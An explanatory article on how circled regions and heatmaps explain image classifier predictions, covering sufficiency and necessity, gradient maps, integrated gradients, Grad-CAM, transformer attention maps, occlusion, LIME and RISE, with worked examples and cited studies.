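# Circled image regions as explanations of a classifier's prediction, and their limits

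## What a circled region in an image claims

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. The best-known version of ImageNet, a photo collection on which researchers have trained and compared many classifiers, has 1,000 labels. To explain why a classifier gave a picture its label, people often mark the part they say led to the label with a circle, a box, an outline or a coloured overlay. Such a mark is a region explanation. It is easy to read, but it can stand for several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

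In an invented example, a photograph shows a grey and white dog in front of a bright red sled. The classifier outputs "husky", and the explanation is a circle around the dog's head.

The classifier computes a class score for every label on its list and predicts the label with the highest score. Most classifiers also convert the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the probability of "husky" can rise only because the raw score for "malamute" has dropped. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they searched for the image with the highest score for a given class.

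Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters across the picture in one layer after another. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined one in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Its second layer responded to corners and patches of colour, while parts of its fourth responded to dog faces and birds' legs. A vision transformer, the main alternative, cuts the picture into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, using weights it computes for each picture. Neither design outputs reasons along with the label. Bau (2024) writes in *Salience Maps* that the reasons are hard to read directly from the network because the computation is too long to follow and a single pixel means very little. Researchers therefore have to construct an explanation after training.

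### Two meanings of "salient"

Researchers often call the circled part "salient", and they call a grid of importance values laid over an image (a heatmap) a "saliency map". Both terms come from the study of human vision, but there a salient thing is one that catches the eye. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, give the example of a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos, which attracts attention whatever the viewer's task. They trace the saliency map to a 1985 model by Koch and Ullman, in which it shows how conspicuous each location in a scene is. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, built a system that combines image features into one such map and then attends to locations in order of decreasing saliency. This map models where attention goes and involves no class score.

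In work on explanations, salient pixels are the ones a classifier relies on for a particular label. The red sled in the husky photograph stands out to almost anyone, which makes it salient in the older sense, but whether it is salient in this newer sense depends on the classifier. One that learned "husky" from pictures of sled teams might rely heavily on the sled, and another might not use it.

Human gaze maps and classifier heatmaps look alike. In *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 45 people who viewed pictures from 12 everyday categories, and compared the resulting gaze maps with heatmaps from three convolutional networks. A gaze map records where people pointed their eyes during a limited time. A network's heatmap has no comparable time scale, and van Dyck and colleagues found that the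 two also differ fundamentally in resolution, so even a side-by-side comparison requires care. *Diptychs of human and machine perceptions* (2020) includes photographs in which human attention goes to faces and eyes, even behind sunglasses, and one in which the classifier's map is close to uniform over the whole picture. A viewer may well find the circle around the husky's head convincing because they looked there first. That makes the circle plausible, but it doesn't show how faithful the circle is, meaning how closely it matches what the model computed.

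### Four readings of one circle

The circle around the head could be correct in at least four senses.

A circle around the head in a photo of a husky could mean that the head is sufficient, so the classifier still outputs "husky" when everything else is hidden. It could also mean that the head is necessary, so the label changes when only the head is hidden. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define both kinds of explanation by treating each pixel as on or off. A pixel that is on keeps its original colour, and a masking value replaces one that is off. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that gives the original label when only those pixels are on, where minimal means that no smaller set within it has the same effect. A necessary explanation is a minimal set that changes the label when only those pixels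 are off.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats sufficiency and necessity as matters of degree. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the whole image. Let $f_S(x)$ be its average output when the region $S$ keeps its pixels and the rest are drawn from a chosen reference distribution, and let $f_\emptyset(x)$ be the average when no original pixels remain. If distance is measured by absolute difference, $S$ is sufficient to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ if $|f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \epsilon$. It is necessary to within $\epsilon$ if $|f_{S^c}(x) - f_\emptyset(x)| \le \epsilon$, where $S^c$ is everything outside $S$. This means that hiding the region gives about the same average output as hiding the whole image, whether or not the predicted label changes.

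The circle can also be read as a claim about sensitivity, that a slight change to the pixels of the head would change the husky score more than an equally slight change elsewhere. Simonyan and colleagues interpret their maps this way, as showing which pixels need to be changed least to affect the score most. Slight changes test how the classifier behaves on pictures almost identical to this one, whereas hiding the head tests it on a very different input, a photograph of a headless dog.

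The last possible reading is that the circle simply marks where the husky is. This is a claim about the photograph, so a person can check it without access to the classifier.

One of these readings can be true of a region when another is false. Suppose the classifier has learned two cues for "husky", the face and the sled, and either is enough. The face is then sufficient but not necessary, because the sled still produces "husky" when the face is hidden. If the classifier needs both cues, the face is necessary but not sufficient. If the score has levelled off, small changes to the face barely affect it, even if the face alone is enough to produce "husky". And if the classifier relies only on the sled, a circle around the dog correctly shows where the husky is, but the circled region is neither sufficient nor necessary for the prediction, and the score is not sensitive to it.

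Real classifiers show the same pattern. The Johns Hopkins group trained a network to decide whether a person in a portrait is smiling, then searched for a small sufficient region and found the mouth. But when they kept everything except the mouth and let an image generator fill the gap, the generator still produced smiles and the classifier still detected them, because the rest of the face indicated a smile. Besides the mouth, the necessary region included mainly the dimples and the eyes. In brain scans with several haemorrhages, the sufficient region covered one or two of them but never all, while the necessary region overlapped every one. A doctor who took the sufficient region for a complete list would miss bleeding that the classifier had responded to. The group also tried several popular explanation methods on 20 scans and 100 portraits. Many found sufficient regions, but none reliably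 found necessary ones. The samples are small, but the result gives some reason to suspect that an unlabelled circle from standard software comes closer to marking a sufficient region than a necessary one.

A region can be sufficient for a label even though adding more of the image changes that label. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, labels "ladybug", and a small set of its pixels that is sufficient for that label. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt, but the complete photograph gives "ladybug" again. Sufficient regions can also be tiny, and the classifier may be much less confident in the label when given only such a region. Across three networks and three image collections, the sufficient regions that Kelly and Chockler's software found averaged about 4% of the image, whereas restoring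 the classifier's original confidence took about 53%. In their picture of a washbasin, the sufficient region kept the label, but confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.04.

What a region explains also depends on which labels are being compared. When Kelly and Chockler masked the muzzle area of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 switched to "guenon", another monkey. That region mattered for telling the two species apart but, it seems, much less for recognising a monkey. Similarly, masking the husky's head might only change the label to "malamute". In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and from "Why Dog?", and argue that people can misread a heatmap when nobody has stated which question it answers. For example, fur texture might separate a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat.

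Location causes the most trouble in practice because it is the only reading that can be checked against human annotations, such as the outline of a dog or a tumour. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that no such annotation exists for the evidence a model relies on, and that if a classifier uses an object's surroundings, even a faithful map will score badly against the object's outline. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell three types of brain tumour apart in magnetic resonance images. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was above 94%, but the peak of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in only 7% of images after ordinary training, and in 13% after training that also rewarded heatmaps for staying consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The heatmap may be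 a poor account of the network, or the network may use something other than the tumour, which is possible because earlier researchers predicted tumour type in this dataset from cues outside the tumour. Akter and colleagues say their figures do not show which explanation is right.

The same doubt arises with an image of a dog beside a book in the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*. A network labels the image "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, but one popular method for explaining the prediction highlights only the area of the book. The chapter calls this senseless but concedes that there is no correct answer to compare it with.

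The same circle around the same head fits all four readings, so a viewer can only learn which one applies from whoever drew it.

### Where the mark comes from

Sometimes a person drew the circled region. Experienced radiologists drew the tumour outlines that Akter and colleagues used as their reference, and they were marking anatomy, not the behaviour of any network. An experimenter may also circle part of a picture to find out how people respond to it, which can teach a good deal about those people but is not evidence about a classifier.

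In other cases the mark is itself a prediction. An object detector is a network that learns to put boxes around objects. Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, can write out the coordinates of a box or a point. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) presents this ability as an interpretable link between what a model describes and where it appears in the image. A person can use the box to check whether the model has located the right object. The box can also be wrong, and *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) is about detecting boxes that land on the wrong object. But a correct box shows only that the location is right. If a model replies "husky" and adds a box around the dog, the box is a second output, produced by a computation as opaque as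 the one that produced the label.

One can test whether the predicted place is also the place that mattered. *AnswerMap* (2026) cuts a picture into eight rows and eight columns, shows a vision-language model each strip alone, asks whether the thing in question is in it, and combines the replies into a map. The map measures something close to sufficiency. On one set of photographs, it ranked the spot where the model had pointed above a random spot 82% of the time. When the researchers greyed out the eighth of the picture that the map ranked highest, 53% of previously correct answers to questions about text in images changed, compared with 8% for random areas of the same size. Predicted and measured places largely agreed for these models, but one can't assume the same for a box drawn by a new model.

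The remaining kind of mark comes from measuring the classifier itself. Someone changes the image and records how the class score changes, or calculates from the network's internals how it would change, and then circles the region where the effect is large. Only this procedure ties the mark to the prediction, and how closely it does so depends on the method.

The two main ways of measuring both date from late 2013. The year before, AlexNet, a convolutional network by Krizhevsky and colleagues, had won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, and hardly anyone could say how it worked. In November 2013 Zeiler and Fergus posted a paper that tested whether a network was using the object or its surroundings. They slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of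 "pomeranian" fell sharply, and with the dog's ball still in view the label became "tennis ball". Bau recalls that until then it was far from clear that a dog classifier might depend on one small part of a picture. In December Simonyan and colleagues posted a faster method, which computes the sensitivity of the class score to every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. They also used their sensitivity maps to estimate where objects were, for that year's ImageNet localization contest. Because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they used colour to extend the marked area to the rest of it before drawing a box. Their error rate was 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%, with a network that had learned from labels alone.

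## Scoring image regions from inside the network

In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, a pixel's importance is its weight. The class score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b$, where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, so the weight $w_i$ is the change in the score when that pixel gets one unit brighter. Deep networks aren't linear, but a linear function approximates them closely for very small changes to a given image. The sensitivity maps of Simonyan and colleagues show the weights of this approximation.

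### Gradient maps

Each of these weights is a gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as one pixel changes. The gradients are computed by a backward pass called backpropagation, which is also used during training to work out how to adjust a network's internal weights. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of the three gradients, kept the largest, and averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored copies of the picture. A bright spot on the map therefore doesn't show whether more light there would raise or lower the husky score.

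Gradient maps often look like scattered dots. According to the chapter *Saliency Maps*, this is because nothing in training keeps the gradient smooth, so it can differ a lot between two nearly identical pictures. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of about 50 copies of the picture, each with random noise added. The averaged map is easier to read, but it describes a group of similar pictures rather than the original alone.

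Averaging helps less when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. The score climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no importance, although the whole score depends on it.

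### Integrated gradients

To get around the flat stretch, Sundararajan and colleagues add up gradients along the way from a baseline image to the actual one. If $x$ is the picture, $x'$ the baseline and $f$ the class score, the value for pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the baseline gradually turns into the picture. With a black baseline, the photograph of the husky brightens from black, and the method measures at each stage how sensitive the score is to each pixel. In the one-input example, the input goes from a baseline of 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of this path and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, which is the full rise in the score.

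The values that integrated gradients assigns to the pixels sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. This property is called completeness. If the picture has a husky score of 0.90 and the black image has one of 0.01, the pixel values sum to 0.89. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the values add up to roughly the right total and to increase the number of steps if they don't. The values can be negative. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the map of one retina was positive around the edges of the lesions and negative inside them, a difference that a circle around each lesion would hide.

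The baseline has a large effect on the result. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition because it contains no objects and its score is close to zero. But the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero for every black pixel in the picture, so the husky's black nose gets no importance however much the classifier relies on it. With a white baseline, the same would happen to white snow. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common baselines, including the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the picture. They argue that every method of this type depends on such a choice, and that researchers should report it along with the heatmap. As evidence that the choices matter, they cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the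 same prediction was below 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with mathematical arguments because they knew of no experiment that could tell a bad map from an accurate map of an odd network. Any steady route from the baseline to the picture gives values with the right total, but they argued that only the straight route always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a different route.

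The conditions are not obviously the right ones, though. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, which go from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which limits the score. Another method averages over every order of switching the inputs on and gives each input half the credit. Both methods' credits add up to the change in score. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

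Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method divides the class score itself among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards, with each neuron passing its share to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron holds 6 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the network's constant terms and small stabilizing terms absorb. The finished map has positive values for pixels that support the label and negative values for pixels that count against it. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the result depends on how the network is wired, because two networks that give the same output for every possible picture can get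 different maps.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

The most familiar heatmaps, with soft red blobs over part of the picture, usually come from methods that trace the prediction back only to the last convolutional layer, not to the pixels. This layer outputs a stack of small grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned filter, such as one for pointed ears, responds at each position.

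Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, redesigned several networks so that very little happens after this layer. The network adds up each channel over all positions (or averages it, which differs only by a constant factor), multiplies each total by a weight for the label, and adds the results to get the class score. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_k$ is the channel's weight, the order of the two sums can be swapped:

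$$\text{class score} = \sum_k w_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the value of the class activation map in one cell, and these values add up exactly to the class score. The map also changes with the label. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. The method requires the network to end in this particular way, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from existing networks and retrain them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

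Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by using gradients in place of the weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the picture through the network and take the raw score $y$ for the chosen label.
2. Compute the gradient of $y$ with respect to every cell of every channel, and average it over the $Z$ positions in the channel. This gives the channel's weight, $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial y / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
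3. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels together cell by cell, and apply ReLU: $L = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)$.
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the picture, blending smoothly between neighbouring cells.

Suppose a tiny network has two channels on a grid of two rows and two columns. The first channel responds to pointed ears, and the second to red paint, which lowers this network's husky score. Their weights are 0.5 and −0.2:

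$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&5\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0.5&-0.2\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap is bright at the top left, faint at the bottom left and blank on the right. It omits the evidence against "husky", −1 and −0.2. With the same weights, a photograph without any red paint would produce the same heatmap, because the second channel would be zero everywhere. Yet if the network ended in the way Zhou and colleagues designed, the score would be 1.3 with the sled and 2.5 without it, a drop of almost half that the heatmap doesn't show.

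Selvaraju and colleagues applied ReLU because they were interested only in features that raise the score. They also report that without it the maps sometimes spread beyond the object and located it less accurately. Better localization is a good reason to use ReLU if the aim is to find the husky, but a weaker one if the aim is to explain the score.

The last step can also mislead, because the blob's smooth outline comes from the blending. For a picture 224 pixels wide and a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each cell stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the heatmap by guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that shows fine edges. The combination shows whiskers and stripes, but in their own example guided backpropagation gives almost the same picture for "tiger cat" as for "boxer", so the fine detail depends little on the label. Guided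 backpropagation also fails randomization tests, which check whether a map changes when someone scrambles the network's weights.

### Cells and the pixels beneath them

Enlarging the grid is valid only if each cell describes the pixels directly beneath it, which is often not the case in a deep network. The area of the image that can affect a cell is called its receptive field. With 3-by-3 filters, a cell in the first layer has a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels. A cell in the second layer combines nine overlapping squares of that size, so its receptive field is 5 by 5, and in the third layer it is 7 by 7. The receptive field grows faster when the network shrinks the grid, and may end up covering most of the image.

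In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested which pixels affect a cell in practice. They chose one cell of the last grid, altered the picture in up to 500 small steps to push that cell's values towards zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a 101-layer network depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. They repeated this with three face-recognition networks. In the shallowest, the cells matched the areas beneath them fairly well, but in the two deeper ones, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face. Zhang and Günther conclude that maps of the Grad-CAM type are unreliable for deep networks. They illustrate this with individual pictures, and their method also follows gradients, so it is unclear how far off a typical map is. Still, a heatmap that is bright over the sky may reflect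 something lower in the picture.

A second problem comes from averaging the gradient. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified VGG16, an older convolutional network, by fixing at zero all the connections from the bottom nine of the 14 rows of the last grid to the layers after it. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, could not influence the score. The network still chose the correct ImageNet label 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this change.

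They then tested it on 200 pictures that had one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the dead zone. A correct map would be blank at the bottom. They measured each map's error by dividing its magnitude in the dead zone (the square root of the sum of squared values) by its magnitude over the whole picture. For Grad-CAM the ratio averaged 0.23 on one half of the pictures and 0.22 on the other. A uniform map would have scored 0.49, so Grad-CAM favoured the area outside the dead zone, but it still regularly highlighted animals that could not have affected the prediction. Six related methods also failed, including EigenCAM, which did no better than a uniform map.

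This can happen in the tiny network above if the later layers ignore the bottom row of the grid. The gradient for the first channel might then be 1 in both top cells and 0 in both bottom cells, which averages to 0.5. The gradient for the second channel might be −0.4 in the top cells and 0 in the bottom cells, which averages to −0.2. These averages are the weights from the example. Grad-CAM applies them to the whole grid, so the bottom left cell gets a value of 0.5 even though nothing there affects the score.

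HiResCAM, another method in the comparison, avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient. In the example, it would leave 4 at the top left and zero everywhere else. In the experiment, its maps were blank throughout the dead zone, which covered 24% of the picture, but they were blank over 61% of the picture in total. The rest of the blank area lay beneath disconnected cells, where pixels could still influence the score through the receptive fields of cells higher up.

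The effect of averaging the gradient depends on the network. Many networks since ResNet, a design from 2015, end much as Zhou and colleagues proposed, with an average over positions followed by one layer of weights. In these networks, the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, so averaging it loses nothing. In VGG16, the later layers can treat each position differently, so averaging can lose information. The greyhound heatmap that covered only the book came from applying Grad-CAM to VGG16. Averaging is one possible cause of that odd result, and the network actually relying on the book is another.

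### Attention maps in vision transformers

A vision transformer's attention map looks like a ready-made heatmap. The transformer represents each patch of the picture as a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a class token, which gathers information about the whole picture. Each layer mixes information between tokens using attention weights, which are positive and add up to one for each token. A layer computes several sets of these weights in parallel, called heads. After the last layer, the classifier typically computes the class scores from the class token. An attention map shows how much weight the class token gave to each patch.

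A patch can have a large weight without being important for the label. The weight measures the patch's share in the mixture, but not what information the patch supplied or how later layers used it. That information might raise the husky score, lower it or have no effect. The weights also don't depend on which label someone wants to explain, so "husky" and "sled" get the same map. In work on text networks, Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that attention is only one of several routes by which an input can affect the output. In a vision transformer, each token also carries its own content past the attention step.

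Attention rollout is meant to account for all the layers. It averages the heads in each layer, adds a term for the content that bypasses attention, and multiplies the layers together. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, object that averaging blurs the differences between heads, and the result is still the same for every label. They also report that some researchers found that shuffling attention weights often leaves a model's prediction unchanged, while others reply that attention can be one explanation of a model's behaviour without being the only one. The shuffling result is the more worrying of the two for a circle meant to mark what drove a label, because a prediction that stays the same after shuffling did not need the original pattern of weights.

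A token may also no longer represent its own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. About 2% of its tokens had values roughly ten times as large as the others, and these were mostly in areas of uniform background. They appeared only in the three largest versions of the model, and only after a third of the training.

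Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on individual tokens to see what the outliers contained. The models identified a patch's position in the picture 42% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 23% of the time from an outlier. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but they were far better for recognizing the content of the whole picture. With a single outlier, a model identified the type of aircraft in 79% of pictures, compared with 17% for an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. So if an attention map highlights a patch of plain snow behind the husky, the snow itself may have had nothing to do with the label, because the token there may contain a summary of the whole picture, including the dog.

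To fix this, they trained networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The outliers disappeared, the attention maps became smoother, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. Registers also affected an automatic method for finding objects from the network's internal features. On one set of photographs, its score rose from 35% to 55% with DINOv2, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions.

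A smoother map isn't necessarily more faithful. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that with registers, the class token no longer draws only on patches. Some of its information may come from the registers, which have no position in the image and so never appear on the map. The patches the map does show may not be where that information came from.

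Several later studies repair existing networks without retraining them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and redirects their output to an extra token when the network runs, with results comparable to trained registers. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, looked for an earlier cause. In 100 photographs, they followed the background patches that received more attention from the class token than any part of the object did. These patches first took in an unusual amount of information from the class token, peaking at layer 15 of DINOv2's large version. Their values grew sharply a few layers later, and the class token concentrated on them only after that.

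When Ma and colleagues blocked patches from receiving information directly from the class token, the size of these outliers fell by 76% and their share of the class token's attention dropped from 29% to 12%. Weaker blocks had correspondingly weaker effects. These results are better evidence of a cause than the timing alone. But more of the freed attention went to ordinary background than to the object. The intervention also changes the network, so a map made this way describes the altered network and may not describe the one that made the original prediction.

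In other recent work, Ayyar and colleagues refine maps built from attention weights by combining the layers separately for each head and keeping only weights well above that head's average. A second version first multiplies the weights by their gradients for the chosen label, so that "husky" and "sled" can get different maps. To test the maps on photographs of Mexican buildings, they removed the patches that each map ranked highest and tracked how quickly the class score fell. The label-specific version averaged 0.28 and attention rollout 0.35, where lower is better. The scores varied by about 0.15 from picture to picture, so the improvement is modest. They also count agreement with human gaze in favour of their maps, but that agreement is a test of plausibility.

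Relevance propagation has needed more extensive changes to work in transformers. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that a simple proportional rule no longer preserves the total relevance there, because the attention weights and the step that rescales each token both depend on the picture. Some methods treat the attention weights as fixed and pass relevance back only through the information being mixed, so a patch gets no credit for directing attention to another patch. AttnLRP (2024) also passes relevance through the calculation of the weights. *HiLRP* (2026) extends this work to transformers that merge neighbouring patches or process the picture in shifting windows, with rules designed to keep the total equal to the class score at every layer. This prevents relevance from getting lost on the way back but doesn't guarantee that it ends up in the right place, since a rule that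 gave the entire score to one corner pixel would also preserve the total.

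## Scoring image regions by covering them

Gradients and relevance rules calculate how much each part of a picture contributed to the score. The alternative is to cover a part, run the classifier again and see how the score changes. This works for any classifier that returns a score, even a commercial one whose internals are secret. It is slow because every altered copy of the picture needs its own run. The result also depends on how much of the picture one covers at a time and on what replaces the covered pixels (the fill).

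### The sliding patch

The simplest procedure is occlusion, for which Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square. The importance of region $i$ is the drop in the class score when the square covers it:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with region } i \text{ covered}).$$

Repeating this at regular steps across the picture gives a heatmap. In Zeiler and Fergus's test on a photograph of a car, the strongest response in the network's last convolutional layer was to lettering on the car, but the heatmap showed that the score was most sensitive to a wheel. So the feature a network responds to most strongly may not be the one the label depends on most.

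Researchers still use the method. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment with visual puzzles, made its heatmaps by moving a black square of 20 by 20 pixels across each image, 10 pixels at a time. The software added up the effects where positions overlapped and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling makes a map easier to see but hides the size of the effect, because the reddest spot looks the same whether covering it lowered the score by 0.8 or by 0.02.

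The size of the square also affects the map. A small square may cover so little of the dog that the score barely moves, while a large one covers the eyes and muzzle together, so their effects can't be told apart. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) warns that the amount covered and the choice of fill can affect the map so much that it becomes hard to interpret.

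### Regions that can replace each other

Suppose a classifier gives "husky" a score of 0.9 if at least one of the dog's eyes is visible, and 0 if neither is. A patch slides across the photograph and covers one eye at a time. Covering either eye alone leaves the score at 0.9 because the other eye is still visible. Each eye therefore gets an importance of zero, and the heatmap is blank, although covering both eyes would reduce the score to 0.

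Now suppose that another classifier needs both eyes. Covering either one takes the score from 0.9 to 0, so each eye gets an importance of 0.9. The two values add up to 1.8, twice the score they are meant to explain. Covering one patch at a time shows whether a region is necessary while everything else stays in view. The results are correct in that sense for both classifiers, but a viewer would be wrong to conclude from the first classifier's blank map that the eyes don't matter.

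Partial overlap between inputs produces a milder version of this problem. In a forecasting test in *TempShap* (2026), two inputs were equally noisy copies of the same signal. Removing each one alone worsened the forecast by amounts that added up to only about half the effect of removing both.

A patch large enough to cover both eyes would solve the problem in this photograph, but cues that can replace each other may be far apart, like the husky's face and the sled. Testing every combination is impractical, because a picture divided into 50 pieces has about a million billion combinations of visible and covered pieces. The methods below either sample some of these combinations at random or search for a useful one.

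### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It replaces the classifier, for pictures similar to the one in question, with a simple formula that a person can read. For images it works as follows:

1. Split the picture into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of segments greyed out.
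3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the class score.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi = e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$.
5. Fit a linear formula $g$ that predicts the score from which segments are visible, by minimizing the weighted squared error $\sum \pi\,(f - g)^2$ over the copies. Only a limited number of segments, such as ten, may appear in the formula.

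A segment's importance is the number that multiplies it in the formula. Software often shows only the segments with positive numbers and greys out the rest.

For the classifier that needs just one eye, there are four kinds of copy: both eyes visible, only the left, only the right, and neither. Their scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0. If all four count equally, and $L$ and $R$ are 1 for a visible eye and 0 for a covered one, the best-fitting formula is

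$$g = 0.225 + 0.45\,L + 0.45\,R .$$

So LIME finds the eyes that the sliding patch missed. But for the classifier that needs both eyes, the formula is $-0.225 + 0.45\,L + 0.45\,R$. The eyes have the same importance as before, and the highlighted picture doesn't show the constant, which is the only difference. The weights in step 4 can change these importances. If copies close to the original get much more weight, the copy without eyes has little effect on the fit, and the result moves closer to that of the sliding patch, with importances near zero for the first classifier and near 0.9 for the second. Changing $\sigma$ can therefore change the explanation even when the classifier stays the same.

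In a test on product reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the benefit of covering several parts of an input at once. They trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words a correct explanation should include. LIME, which removes several words at once, recovered over 90% of those words on average. Removing one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction.

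A linear formula can't describe everything. In the example, it predicts 1.125 for the complete picture, whose actual score is 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the sampled copies and showing this to the user. They also point out that segments can't explain some behaviour. If a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", no single segment is responsible. LIME also never refines its division into segments, so if one segment contains both the dog's ear and a piece of the sled, it can't separate them.

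### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, did without segments and without a fitted formula. Their method covers random parts of the picture thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to masks that left the score high. If $M_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ masks, with values near 1 where the picture stays visible and near 0 where it goes dark, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

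$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda),$$

where $I \odot M_i$ is the picture multiplied by the mask, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value.

RISE makes each mask from a grid of 7 by 7 cells. It keeps each cell with a probability of one half, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the picture and shifts it by a random amount. Switching individual pixels on and off would create patterns that can change a classifier's score erratically, and there would be far too many possible masks to sample. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. For comparison, they used a sliding square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time, which needs 441 positions on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

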